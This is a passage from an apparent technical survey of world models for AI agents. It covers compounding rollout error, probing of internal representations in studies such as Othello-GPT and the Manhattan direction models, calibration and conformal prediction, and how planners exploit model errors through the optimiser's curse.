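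Both runs start in the same state, so the prediction of the first reward is exact. After one transition, the two distributions over states differ by at most $e$. Each further transition adds at most another $e$, because applying the same rule to two distributions can't move them further apart. By the time of the $t$-th reward, the distributions differ by at most $(t-1)e$, and the expected reward is therefore off by at most $R(t-1)e$. Adding up the steps gives

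$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}R\,(t-1)\,e\;=\;R\,e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

where $\hat J$ is the predicted total reward and $J$ the real one. Researchers call this kind of result a simulation lemma. With $e=0.02$ and $R=1$, the prediction for a ten-step plan can be off by at most 0.9 points out of a possible 10. For a 30-step plan, the limit is 8.7 points out of 30. Tripling the horizon makes the possible error almost ten times as large, because an early mistake can affect every later reward. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice the bound, since the planner may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one.

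The real error is often much smaller than the bound. Many mistakes don't affect the reward, as with the differently worded states in TextWorld. Others disappear later in the rollout. If the model predicts that someone will reach the bus stop a minute earlier than they actually do, the rest of the rollout can still be right, because the person boards the same bus either way.

The error can also be larger than it was on the test data. The bound requires $e$ to cover every state and action the plan reaches, but a score of 98% is an average over the test data. If the 2% of cases the model gets wrong are all failed payments, it could be wrong about every plan that involves buying something. Accuracy can also fall during a rollout, because each mistake becomes part of the input for the next prediction and may lead to states the training data doesn't cover. A planner makes this worse if it tends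 to select plans whose results the model overestimates.

### Keeping rollouts close to reality

Observing the real state from time to time keeps an agent's old errors from building up. Suppose the agent observes every five steps of a 30-step task, with $e=0.02$ and $R=1$ as before. Each five-step forecast can then be off by at most 0.2 points, and all six together by at most 1.2, compared with 8.7 for a single 30-step forecast. The real search results in WebShop had a large effect of this kind, and new observations also helped the simulated robot arm in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests. Observing comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, and it doesn't reveal facts that the screen or camera can't show.

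Shorter rollouts also give the model fewer chances to make errors, which is one reason WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. But a rollout that ends too far from the goal can make a good plan look bad, so engineers have to choose the length by measuring success on the actual task.

Multi-step training addresses the model itself. In ordinary training, every prediction starts from a real state, so the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. Engineers can instead feed its predictions back in for $K$ steps and compare each one with the recording:

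$$\mathcal L_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|F(\hat s_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1})-s_{t+k}\big\|^2,\qquad \hat s_t=s_t$$

Here $F$ is the world model and $\hat s$ a predicted state. Training with this loss rewards the model for returning to the correct trajectory after a small error. It suits models that predict numbers, such as features, better than models that generate text. It also works less well when outcomes depend heavily on chance. If the bus came in the recording but not in the rollout, the later states shouldn't match, and forcing them to match can teach the model to predict a blurred average. None of the experiments described here measures how much multi-step training alone improves a pretrained model.

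The evidence is clearer for continuing to train a model on the states its agent reaches. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares two world models in the science environment while an agent learns. One continued to be trained on the agent's new experience and predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly throughout. The other stayed fixed, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 68% as the agent's behaviour changed. The updated model also predicted about three quarters of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed one.

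Engineers can also make each step cover more time, so that a rollout needs fewer predictions. Suppose a model predicts five of the old steps at once. Five separate predictions at 98% accuracy are all correct 90.4% of the time, so the longer step reduces errors only if the model gets it right more often than that. If the model got it right 95% of the time, the share of error-free rollouts over 30 of the old steps would rise from 55% to 74%. These figures are hypothetical, and predicting five steps at once may be much harder than predicting one. The planner also loses the chance to change course within each long step, and the model may skip over a brief event, such as a collision, that should have ruled out the plan.

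## What the models represent internally

Two models can predict equally well on a test and still fail in different places, because one has learned how the environment works while the other relies on shortcuts that happen to fit the test. Researchers look inside networks to tell them apart, but people often confuse three claims about what they find. The weakest is that someone can decode the state of the world from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the station example, this could mean decoding whether a bus is on its way. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that changing it would change the predicted arrival time. The strongest, which a planner needs, is that the network can reliably predict the results of actions nobody took, such as trying a new route to the station.

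### Reading and editing activations

Researchers test whether a network's activations $h$ contain information about the state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the state from $h$. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and a nonlinear probe adds another layer. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by editing the activations until the probe predicts a different state, then running the rest of the network and checking whether its output changes to match.

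Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tests to Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Nonlinear probes could tell whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations $x$ in small steps:

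$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with one square changed, $L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on $B'$. In 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of wrong moves from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked about as well in another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach (2.59 to 0.06), so the network could apply what it had learned to boards outside its training data.

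A network can represent information that a probe fails to find. In the Othello study, linear probes never got below a 20% error rate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes and edits worked once they used that description of the board.

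A successful probe can also mislead. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers in every context, and found that they passed the controls several earlier studies had used to rule out simple word associations. A probe that finds a city's location in a language model may therefore be picking up which words tend to appear near the city's name. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to train the same probe on random labels. If the probe does well on those too, it may just be memorising words.

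Recent studies have found decodable states in much larger models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models sequences from a process with hidden states. The best possible predictor of such a sequence would track the probability of each hidden state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities much better than shuffled or random ones. For video, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed three generators for whether a clip was physically plausible. The probes matched, and often beat, probes on networks designed for understanding video. But video models still generate physically wrong clips, so encoding this information doesn't ensure physically plausible output.

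### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how a model can pass both a prediction test and a probe without representing its environment coherently. They trained three language models on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, one using shortest paths, another using shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and the third using random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips.

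Checking that the next turn is legal is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Their stricter compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

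| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score (best = 1) | Valid trips with no detours | Valid trips with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The street map that the researchers drew from the random-walk model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

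The detours matter most for planning, because a planner also makes the model continue from actions the model would not have chosen. The two models trained on efficient routes had rarely seen a wrong turn and couldn't recover from one. The random-walk model coped well despite its impossible map, so an agent doesn't need a fully coherent map for every task. That model's success probably comes largely from the variety of its training routes, though it also had the most data. Model size alone can't explain it, since the model trained on altered shortest paths also had 1.5 billion parameters.

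### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A model can also learn to predict something almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it on many small datasets whose answers depended only on the planets' true state (their masses, relative positions and velocities). A model that had organised its knowledge around this state should give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

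The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different wrong formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't include distance. A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law from the same data. In a small test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly at filling in missing force values, though the researchers didn't tell them in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

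The network arguably didn't need to represent forces to predict undisturbed orbits, since Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry decades before Isaac Newton explained them. But a planner might need to predict what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine, and the geometry of undisturbed orbits isn't enough for that.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to design choices, such as representing positions in a way that doesn't build in which ones are close together, rather than to anything inherent in this kind of network. The amount of history the network saw also mattered, since it learned a Keplerian model from a long history and a Newtonian model, based on forces, from a short one.

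### What a capable agent must contain

The taxi and orbit studies start with a good predictor and test what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts with a capable agent instead, and proves that if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone can recover a transition model from its choices alone, without looking at its activations.

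The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

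The recovery procedure works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the bus comes, and tells the agent to wait at the stop 20 times. If the agent starts by pressing the left-hand button, it succeeds if the bus comes at most $r$ times. If it starts with the right-hand button, it succeeds if the bus comes more than $r$ times. The researcher repeats the question with different values of $r$. If the bus really comes three times in four, a perfect agent presses the right-hand button for every $r$ up to 14 and the left-hand one from 15 onwards. The switch at $r = 15$ gives an estimate of 15/20 = 0.75. The researcher can recover the whole transition model by offering similar bets about every state, action and next state.

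If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Twenty waits need $n=41$ sub-goals, one for the button and two for each wait. The estimate for the bus is then off by at most 0.10 for a perfect agent, and by at most 0.14 for an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in 100, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.022, so the estimate could be zero or about three times the true value.

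The guarantee requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step. Such an agent can succeed by picking the action most likely to work, without representing how likely it is to work. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the procedure recovered a fairly accurate model as long as the agent did well on average, even though it failed completely at some goals.

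*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Its goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has, and the agent has unlimited time. Wandering at random then carries out the bets as well as any other method, so the agent only needs to know which bet is better. If the goals referred only to what it can observe, the agent might not need to know the hidden transitions.

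The theorem implies little about a pretrained predictor, because accurate prediction doesn't establish that an agent can achieve the required goals. The taxi models don't contradict the theorem, because reaching one destination is a goal with $n=1$, for which the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. To rely on the guarantee, engineers would have to show that their agent does nearly as well as possible on the goals used in the proof.

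### Losing track as tasks grow

An agent can know the rules and still lose track of the current state. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied this in three simulated tasks: moving objects between containers, navigating rooms with locked doors, and calling software tools in the right order. After each action, a language model updated a written record of the state. Song and Cai compared this record with the true state but did not measure the model's activations.

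The experiments varied the number of items to track and the number of conditions each action depended on, with 100 runs per setting. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five items and never with 20 or more. A constant error rate per item would not explain such a steep fall. If every item had the same small, independent chance of going wrong at each step, an agent that succeeded 99% of the time with five items would still succeed about 96% of the time with 20 over the same number of steps. The error rate per item must therefore have risen with the number of items, unless the larger puzzles were harder in some other way, such as needing more of the 40 steps allowed.

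Among failed runs near the drop, the record went wrong before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, typically two steps earlier, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The record was still 79% to 88% accurate three steps before the invalid action, but only 37% to 46% accurate by the time of the action.

The drop came at a state size of about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. Larger models didn't always reach a larger state size before the drop, and all four are far behind the best models of late 2026. Song and Cai chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a sharp drop on it, so performance on other tasks may decline more gradually.

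### What internal evidence adds to behavioural tests

Internal evidence can help engineers see why a prediction is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 options. In one setting, a probe on the final layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time. In those cases the model had the information but didn't use it, so more facts might not help. For questions about cause and effect, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such findings. The probe's answer must reverse when cause and effect are swapped, and a random direction in the activations must do no better than chance.

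Probes can also improve a planner's choices directly. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a test of probes on driving planners that gradually turn noise into a trajectory. In three of four settings, selecting trajectories with probes at the first step gave better results than using a score based on the true quality of the planner's preview at that step. Together with the two-step warning in Song and Cai's tasks, this suggests that a monitor could sometimes catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it.

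Most probes read only the current state, but planning requires predicting what an action would change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes also giving the probe a candidate action and having it predict the resulting state. This is closer to what a planner needs, but a flexible enough probe might learn the environment's rules itself instead of finding them in the network.

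Internal evidence does not replace testing a model on unusual actions. Probes recovered the taxi's location more than 90% of the time from models trained on efficient routes, but those models still failed when a few random turns took them off course. Internal evidence is most useful for explaining and warning of such failures, while detours are the better test of whether a planner can rely on the model.

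## Whether the model knows when it is wrong

An agent has to choose an action before it can compare the world model's prediction with what happens, so it has to rely on the model's own estimate of how likely the prediction is to be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that if this estimate is too low, a planner can rank a plan as reliable when its consequences are not.

### What calibration means

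A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Suppose a world model forecasts on each of 200 mornings whether the bus will come.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Bus came | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 75% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The model is right about the middle group and too extreme about the others. Researchers often summarise the gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each group by its size:

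$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|f_b-p_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $p_b$ is the stated probability, and $f_b$ is the observed frequency. For the bus, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast useful. The bus came on 150 of the 200 mornings, so a model that forecast 75% every day would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which mornings to walk.

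### Chance and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose two models both predict a 75% chance that the bus will come tomorrow. One has data from thousands of mornings, and the bus came on three-quarters of them. The other has no data about this line, and assigns a 75% chance that it runs every day and a 25% chance that it has closed.

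The two forecasts lead to the same choice for a single trip, but they differ over ten mornings. The well-informed model predicts seven or eight buses, while the ignorant one, which can't tell whether the line has closed, predicts either ten or none. A planner that treats this ignorance as chance would draw a new outcome for each morning and put the probability of ten mornings without a bus at about one in a million ($0.25^{10}$), when it should be one in four. It would also miss the value of visiting the stop once to find out whether the line has closed, because visits don't help predict a bus that comes at random. A planner should therefore average over random outcomes and keep a fallback ready, but when the model lacks information, the planner should look for it first and avoid actions that it can't undo.

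### How confident language models are

Engineers can read a language model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask the model to state how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on the other.

Pretraining tends to calibrate a model's token probabilities. If tokens given a 70% probability appeared only 60% of the time, the model could reduce its training loss by lowering that probability. But a planner needs the probability of an outcome, which many sentences could describe. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on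 this measure. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke the calibration, and so did letting a model reason step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust the probability of an outcome only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to reach that outcome. It often can't if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. They tested question answering, not next-state prediction, but their theory gives reason to doubt the confidence of simulators such as WebWorld and Qwen-AgentWorld, because they reason before they predict.

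In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training weakened the match. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such losses of calibration to training that concentrates probability on preferred responses without making them correspondingly more accurate. It adds that even perfectly calibrated token probabilities don't measure truth, since a false statement can be a likely continuation.

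Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models' stated confidence is too high on average, most of all on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks put their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% succeeded. Their average confidence was still 65% at the end.

Fine-tuning on real outcomes can greatly improve a model's accuracy and calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether small language models could predict how a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would rate a comment. With examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, the models were overconfident and did worse than a simple statistical baseline. The larger model was more accurate but less well calibrated. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.536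 to 0.758 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.2 to 0.006.

The format of the prediction also affects how easy it is to measure the model's confidence. MLE-World, the simulator of machine-learning programs, has a single token for each type of error and writes that token before any of the terminal output, so Ko and colleagues can read the probability of each outcome directly.

### Too little variety

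A planner often estimates probabilities by sampling several futures, so the samples must vary as much as real outcomes do. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a language model can represent the right distribution and still fail to sample from it. Larger models don't always sample better. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), language models generated 1,000 random locations in a grid world, and the smaller models' output varied more and handled large sets of possibilities better.

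*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading video models on nine scenes with known odds, such as a die roll and a ball falling through ten rows of pegs. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene. Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die every time, so its total variation distance from a fair die was 5/6, or 0.83, the largest possible. Most models also dropped too many balls into the central bin, which should catch 24.6% of them. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The others may be too, since 32 videos are enough to detect only large errors.

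A planner can choose the worse action if the model's sampled futures lack variety. In the station example, waiting for the bus is worth 7.5 points and walking is worth 8. If every sampled future shows the most likely outcome, in which the bus comes, waiting appears to be worth 10 and the planner chooses to wait.

### Confidence estimates for video models

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, proposed a method called S-QUBED that needs no access to a model's internals. A language model rewrites a prompt in ten more specific ways, and the video model generates ten videos from each version. S-QUBED then splits the total uncertainty, measured as entropy $h$, into two parts:

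$$h(V\mid \ell)=h(Z\mid \ell)+h(V\mid Z)$$

Here $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ is a more specific version of it, and $V$ is the video. The spread among the specific prompts, $h(Z\mid\ell)$, measures how vague the original prompt was, which the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty. The spread among videos generated from the same specific prompt, $h(V\mid Z)$, counts as the model's ignorance.

This division doesn't suit a planner, because it would classify a model that correctly showed all six faces of a die as lacking knowledge and one that always showed the same face as having it. The evidence for S-QUBED is also limited to ranking. Videos with higher estimated uncertainty tended to be less accurate, clearly on one dataset and less clearly on another, but that doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size.

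Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, introduced C3, a method that trains a small network to estimate a video model's confidence from its internal features. For each small part of each frame, the network estimates the probability $q$ that the part is accurate, meaning that its error is below a chosen threshold. One version of the training loss is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 if not. If parts of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average loss is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$, so training pushes $q$ toward the true frequency.

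On recordings of a robot arm, C3 had low calibration error and highlighted invented objects, such as a carrot that suddenly appeared. But its confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 for a version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for one with an adjustable threshold). Calibration error could still be low because most parts of most frames were accurate, and a network can be calibrated without reliably separating accurate parts from inaccurate ones. C3 also flagged problems in 50 recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting and other changes, although its theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data.

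In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) pretrain a group of predictors on video without action labels. The loss makes their predictions spread out as the horizon grows, so the model is less confident about the more distant future. After fine-tuning, the model did better than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks. Increasing uncertainty with the horizon is a sensible default, but uncertainty does not always grow. The position of a ball rolling around a bowl is harder to predict one second ahead than one minute ahead, when the ball will be at the bottom.

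### Predicting hallucinations

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed study of when generative world models go wrong. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks such as robot control and arcade games, and kept ten more tasks for testing. They found three kinds of hallucination. The model can misperceive the scene, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. It can ignore the action. Its rollout can also drift into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

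Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that require no knowledge of the true outcome:

- The predicted features change when the model turns them into an image and encodes that image again.
- The prediction keeps shifting during the later passes of noise removal.
- Predictions that start from different random noise disagree.

Each of the three measures was divided by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raises all of them. On about 9,000 new clips from the training tasks, each measure's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.8 in absolute value.

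The model hallucinated mostly in situations that the data covered poorly, so Hansen and Wang tried to improve the coverage. Sampling every task equally during training, instead of letting tasks with long episodes dominate, reduced all three warning signs. For each of the ten new tasks, they collected 50 episodes in several ways, fine-tuned the model, and used it with a CEM planner.

| Extra data from the new tasks | Planner's score (0 to 1) |
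|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed likely to hallucinate | 0.325 |
| Expert play | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

The paper concludes that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. This explanation fits these tasks well, but it doesn't fit every kind of error. For example, more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistaken refund forecast. Disagreement between random samples is also a doubtful sign of error when outcomes depend on chance, since a correct model of a die should produce different faces.

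### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If $K$ members each predict a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The left-hand term estimates chance. The right-hand term measures disagreement, which serves as an estimate of ignorance because the members fit the same data but can differ where there is little of it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use it in two ways. Their agent explores where the members disagree, and it leaves unreliable imagined rollouts out of its policy training.

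The members of an ensemble can also all make the same error. Five models trained on the refund records would all predict success about 85% of the time, so their disagreement would indicate almost no ignorance, even though the agent succeeds only 32% of the time. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network also share the mistakes they inherit from it. Training several large video models from scratch would avoid these inherited mistakes, but that takes far too much computation for most teams. An ensemble's confidence can also stay high after the environment's dynamics change.

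Even when disagreement among networks rises with prediction error, it can be a poor estimate of the error's size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that the disagreement among five networks closely followed their prediction error in long rollouts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates from the same line of robot models. In one-step forecasts, higher uncertainty went with larger errors for 44 of the 45 quantities predicted. But the true values fell within one standard deviation of the forecast much less often than the expected rate of about 68%, especially at long horizons. Knowing which forecasts are more uncertain is enough to decide where to collect data, but a planner that weighs risk against reward also needs an accurate estimate of how large the errors are likely to be.

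### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction corrects the scale using the model's past errors. It works with any model, however poor, and takes four steps:

1. Set aside some recorded cases that played no part in training.
2. Have the model predict each one, and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the $n$ errors and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
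4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction to get a range.

Suppose a model predicts how long trips to the station take, and its errors on 19 past trips, in minutes, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 4.0 and 6.5. For 90% coverage, $k$ = (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 4.0. If the model predicts 24 minutes for the next trip, the range is 20 to 28 minutes, which leaves enough time to catch a train that leaves in 30 minutes.

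This reasoning assumes only that the new trip is the same sort of case as the old ones. If it is, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors, and in 18 of those ranks it is no larger than 4.0. The 90% is an average over all trips, so the range may be too wide for easy trips and too narrow for hard ones. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses past errors in the same way to set the horizon, the number of rollout steps an agent can trust.

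### When the planner chooses the cases

A planner breaks that assumption. Suppose 90% of the recorded trips followed familiar routes, where the error stays within four minutes 95% of the time, and 10% followed unfamiliar routes, where it does so only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. If the planner rates the unfamiliar routes as better and takes them on 80% of trips, coverage drops to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 55%, even though the model and the roads are the same.

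Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured a drop of the same size on 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm. When they drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, ranges meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%.

Weighting the calibration errors can repair this. If the planner takes a kind of trip three times as often as people did in the records, each error from such a trip counts three times. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the weight is

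$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $d$ is how often each state occurs and $\pi$ how often the agent takes each action there. Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights with a classifier that learned to tell old cases from new ones without seeing the outcomes. Coverage rose to 90.9%. They also prove that errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the planner's true distribution of cases and the estimated one.

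Weighting left 500 cases with only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Mittal and Gupta also tested the method under favourable conditions. They created the shift by resampling and gave the classifier the one feature that defined it, whereas a real planner's preferences may be much harder to describe. The method requires the environment to respond to each action as it did before, and the calibration data must include every kind of action the planner might choose. Adaptive versions, which some safety filters use, widen the range only after recent misses.

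Changing the planner or its goal changes which cases the planner selects, so *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends rechecking a model's confidence after every policy update. It also recommends deciding in advance what the agent should do when confidence is low, such as shortening its rollouts, valuing plans more conservatively, asking for more data or stopping safely.

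## Why planners select the model's mistakes

An action can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value therefore tends to pick overestimated actions, even if the model's errors average zero.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose $n$ actions all have the same true value $v$. The model estimates the value of action $i$ as $v+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average. But the planner picks the largest one, which exceeds the true value by an average of

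$$m_n=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)\big]$$

This is 0 for one action, about 1.5 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A short calculation limits how fast it can grow. For any $t>0$,

$$\exp(t\,m_n)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(t\max_i\varepsilon_i)\big]\;\le\;\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(t\,\varepsilon_i)\big]=n\exp(t^2/2)$$

Taking logarithms and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$ gives $m_n\le\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The overestimate keeps growing as search increases, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

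The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It shrinks when the actions' true values differ, because an error is then less likely to change which action ranks first. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 and the planner finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

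Errors that all actions share matter less, because they cancel out in the comparison. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average overestimate falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$. For 100 actions and a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 2.5 to 1.25. An error that only some actions share is more dangerous. The refund model described earlier overrates every plan that includes a request, so comparing more of these plans would not reveal the mistake.

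The standard correction, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing. If true values vary around an average $\bar v$ with variance $\sigma_v^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the best guess after seeing an estimate $\hat v$ is

$$\bar v+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(\hat v-\bar v)$$

When the errors are as large as the real differences between actions, half of an estimate's lead over the average is error. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and correcting for the error only lowers its estimated value.

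### When some predictions are worse than others

The harm comes when the model is less accurate about some actions than about others. Suppose an agent knows one familiar route worth 8 points, and the model predicts its value exactly. Some unfamiliar routes are worth 5 points each, and the model's errors for these have a standard deviation of 2. Each unfamiliar route has about a 7% chance of looking better than the familiar one.

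| Unfamiliar routes considered | Chance of choosing one | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

With 100 unfamiliar routes, the planner predicts about 10 points but gets 5. More search made the result worse because it gave the planner more chances to find a large error. This is called model exploitation. Pretrained models are prone to it because their training data covers some actions much better than others.

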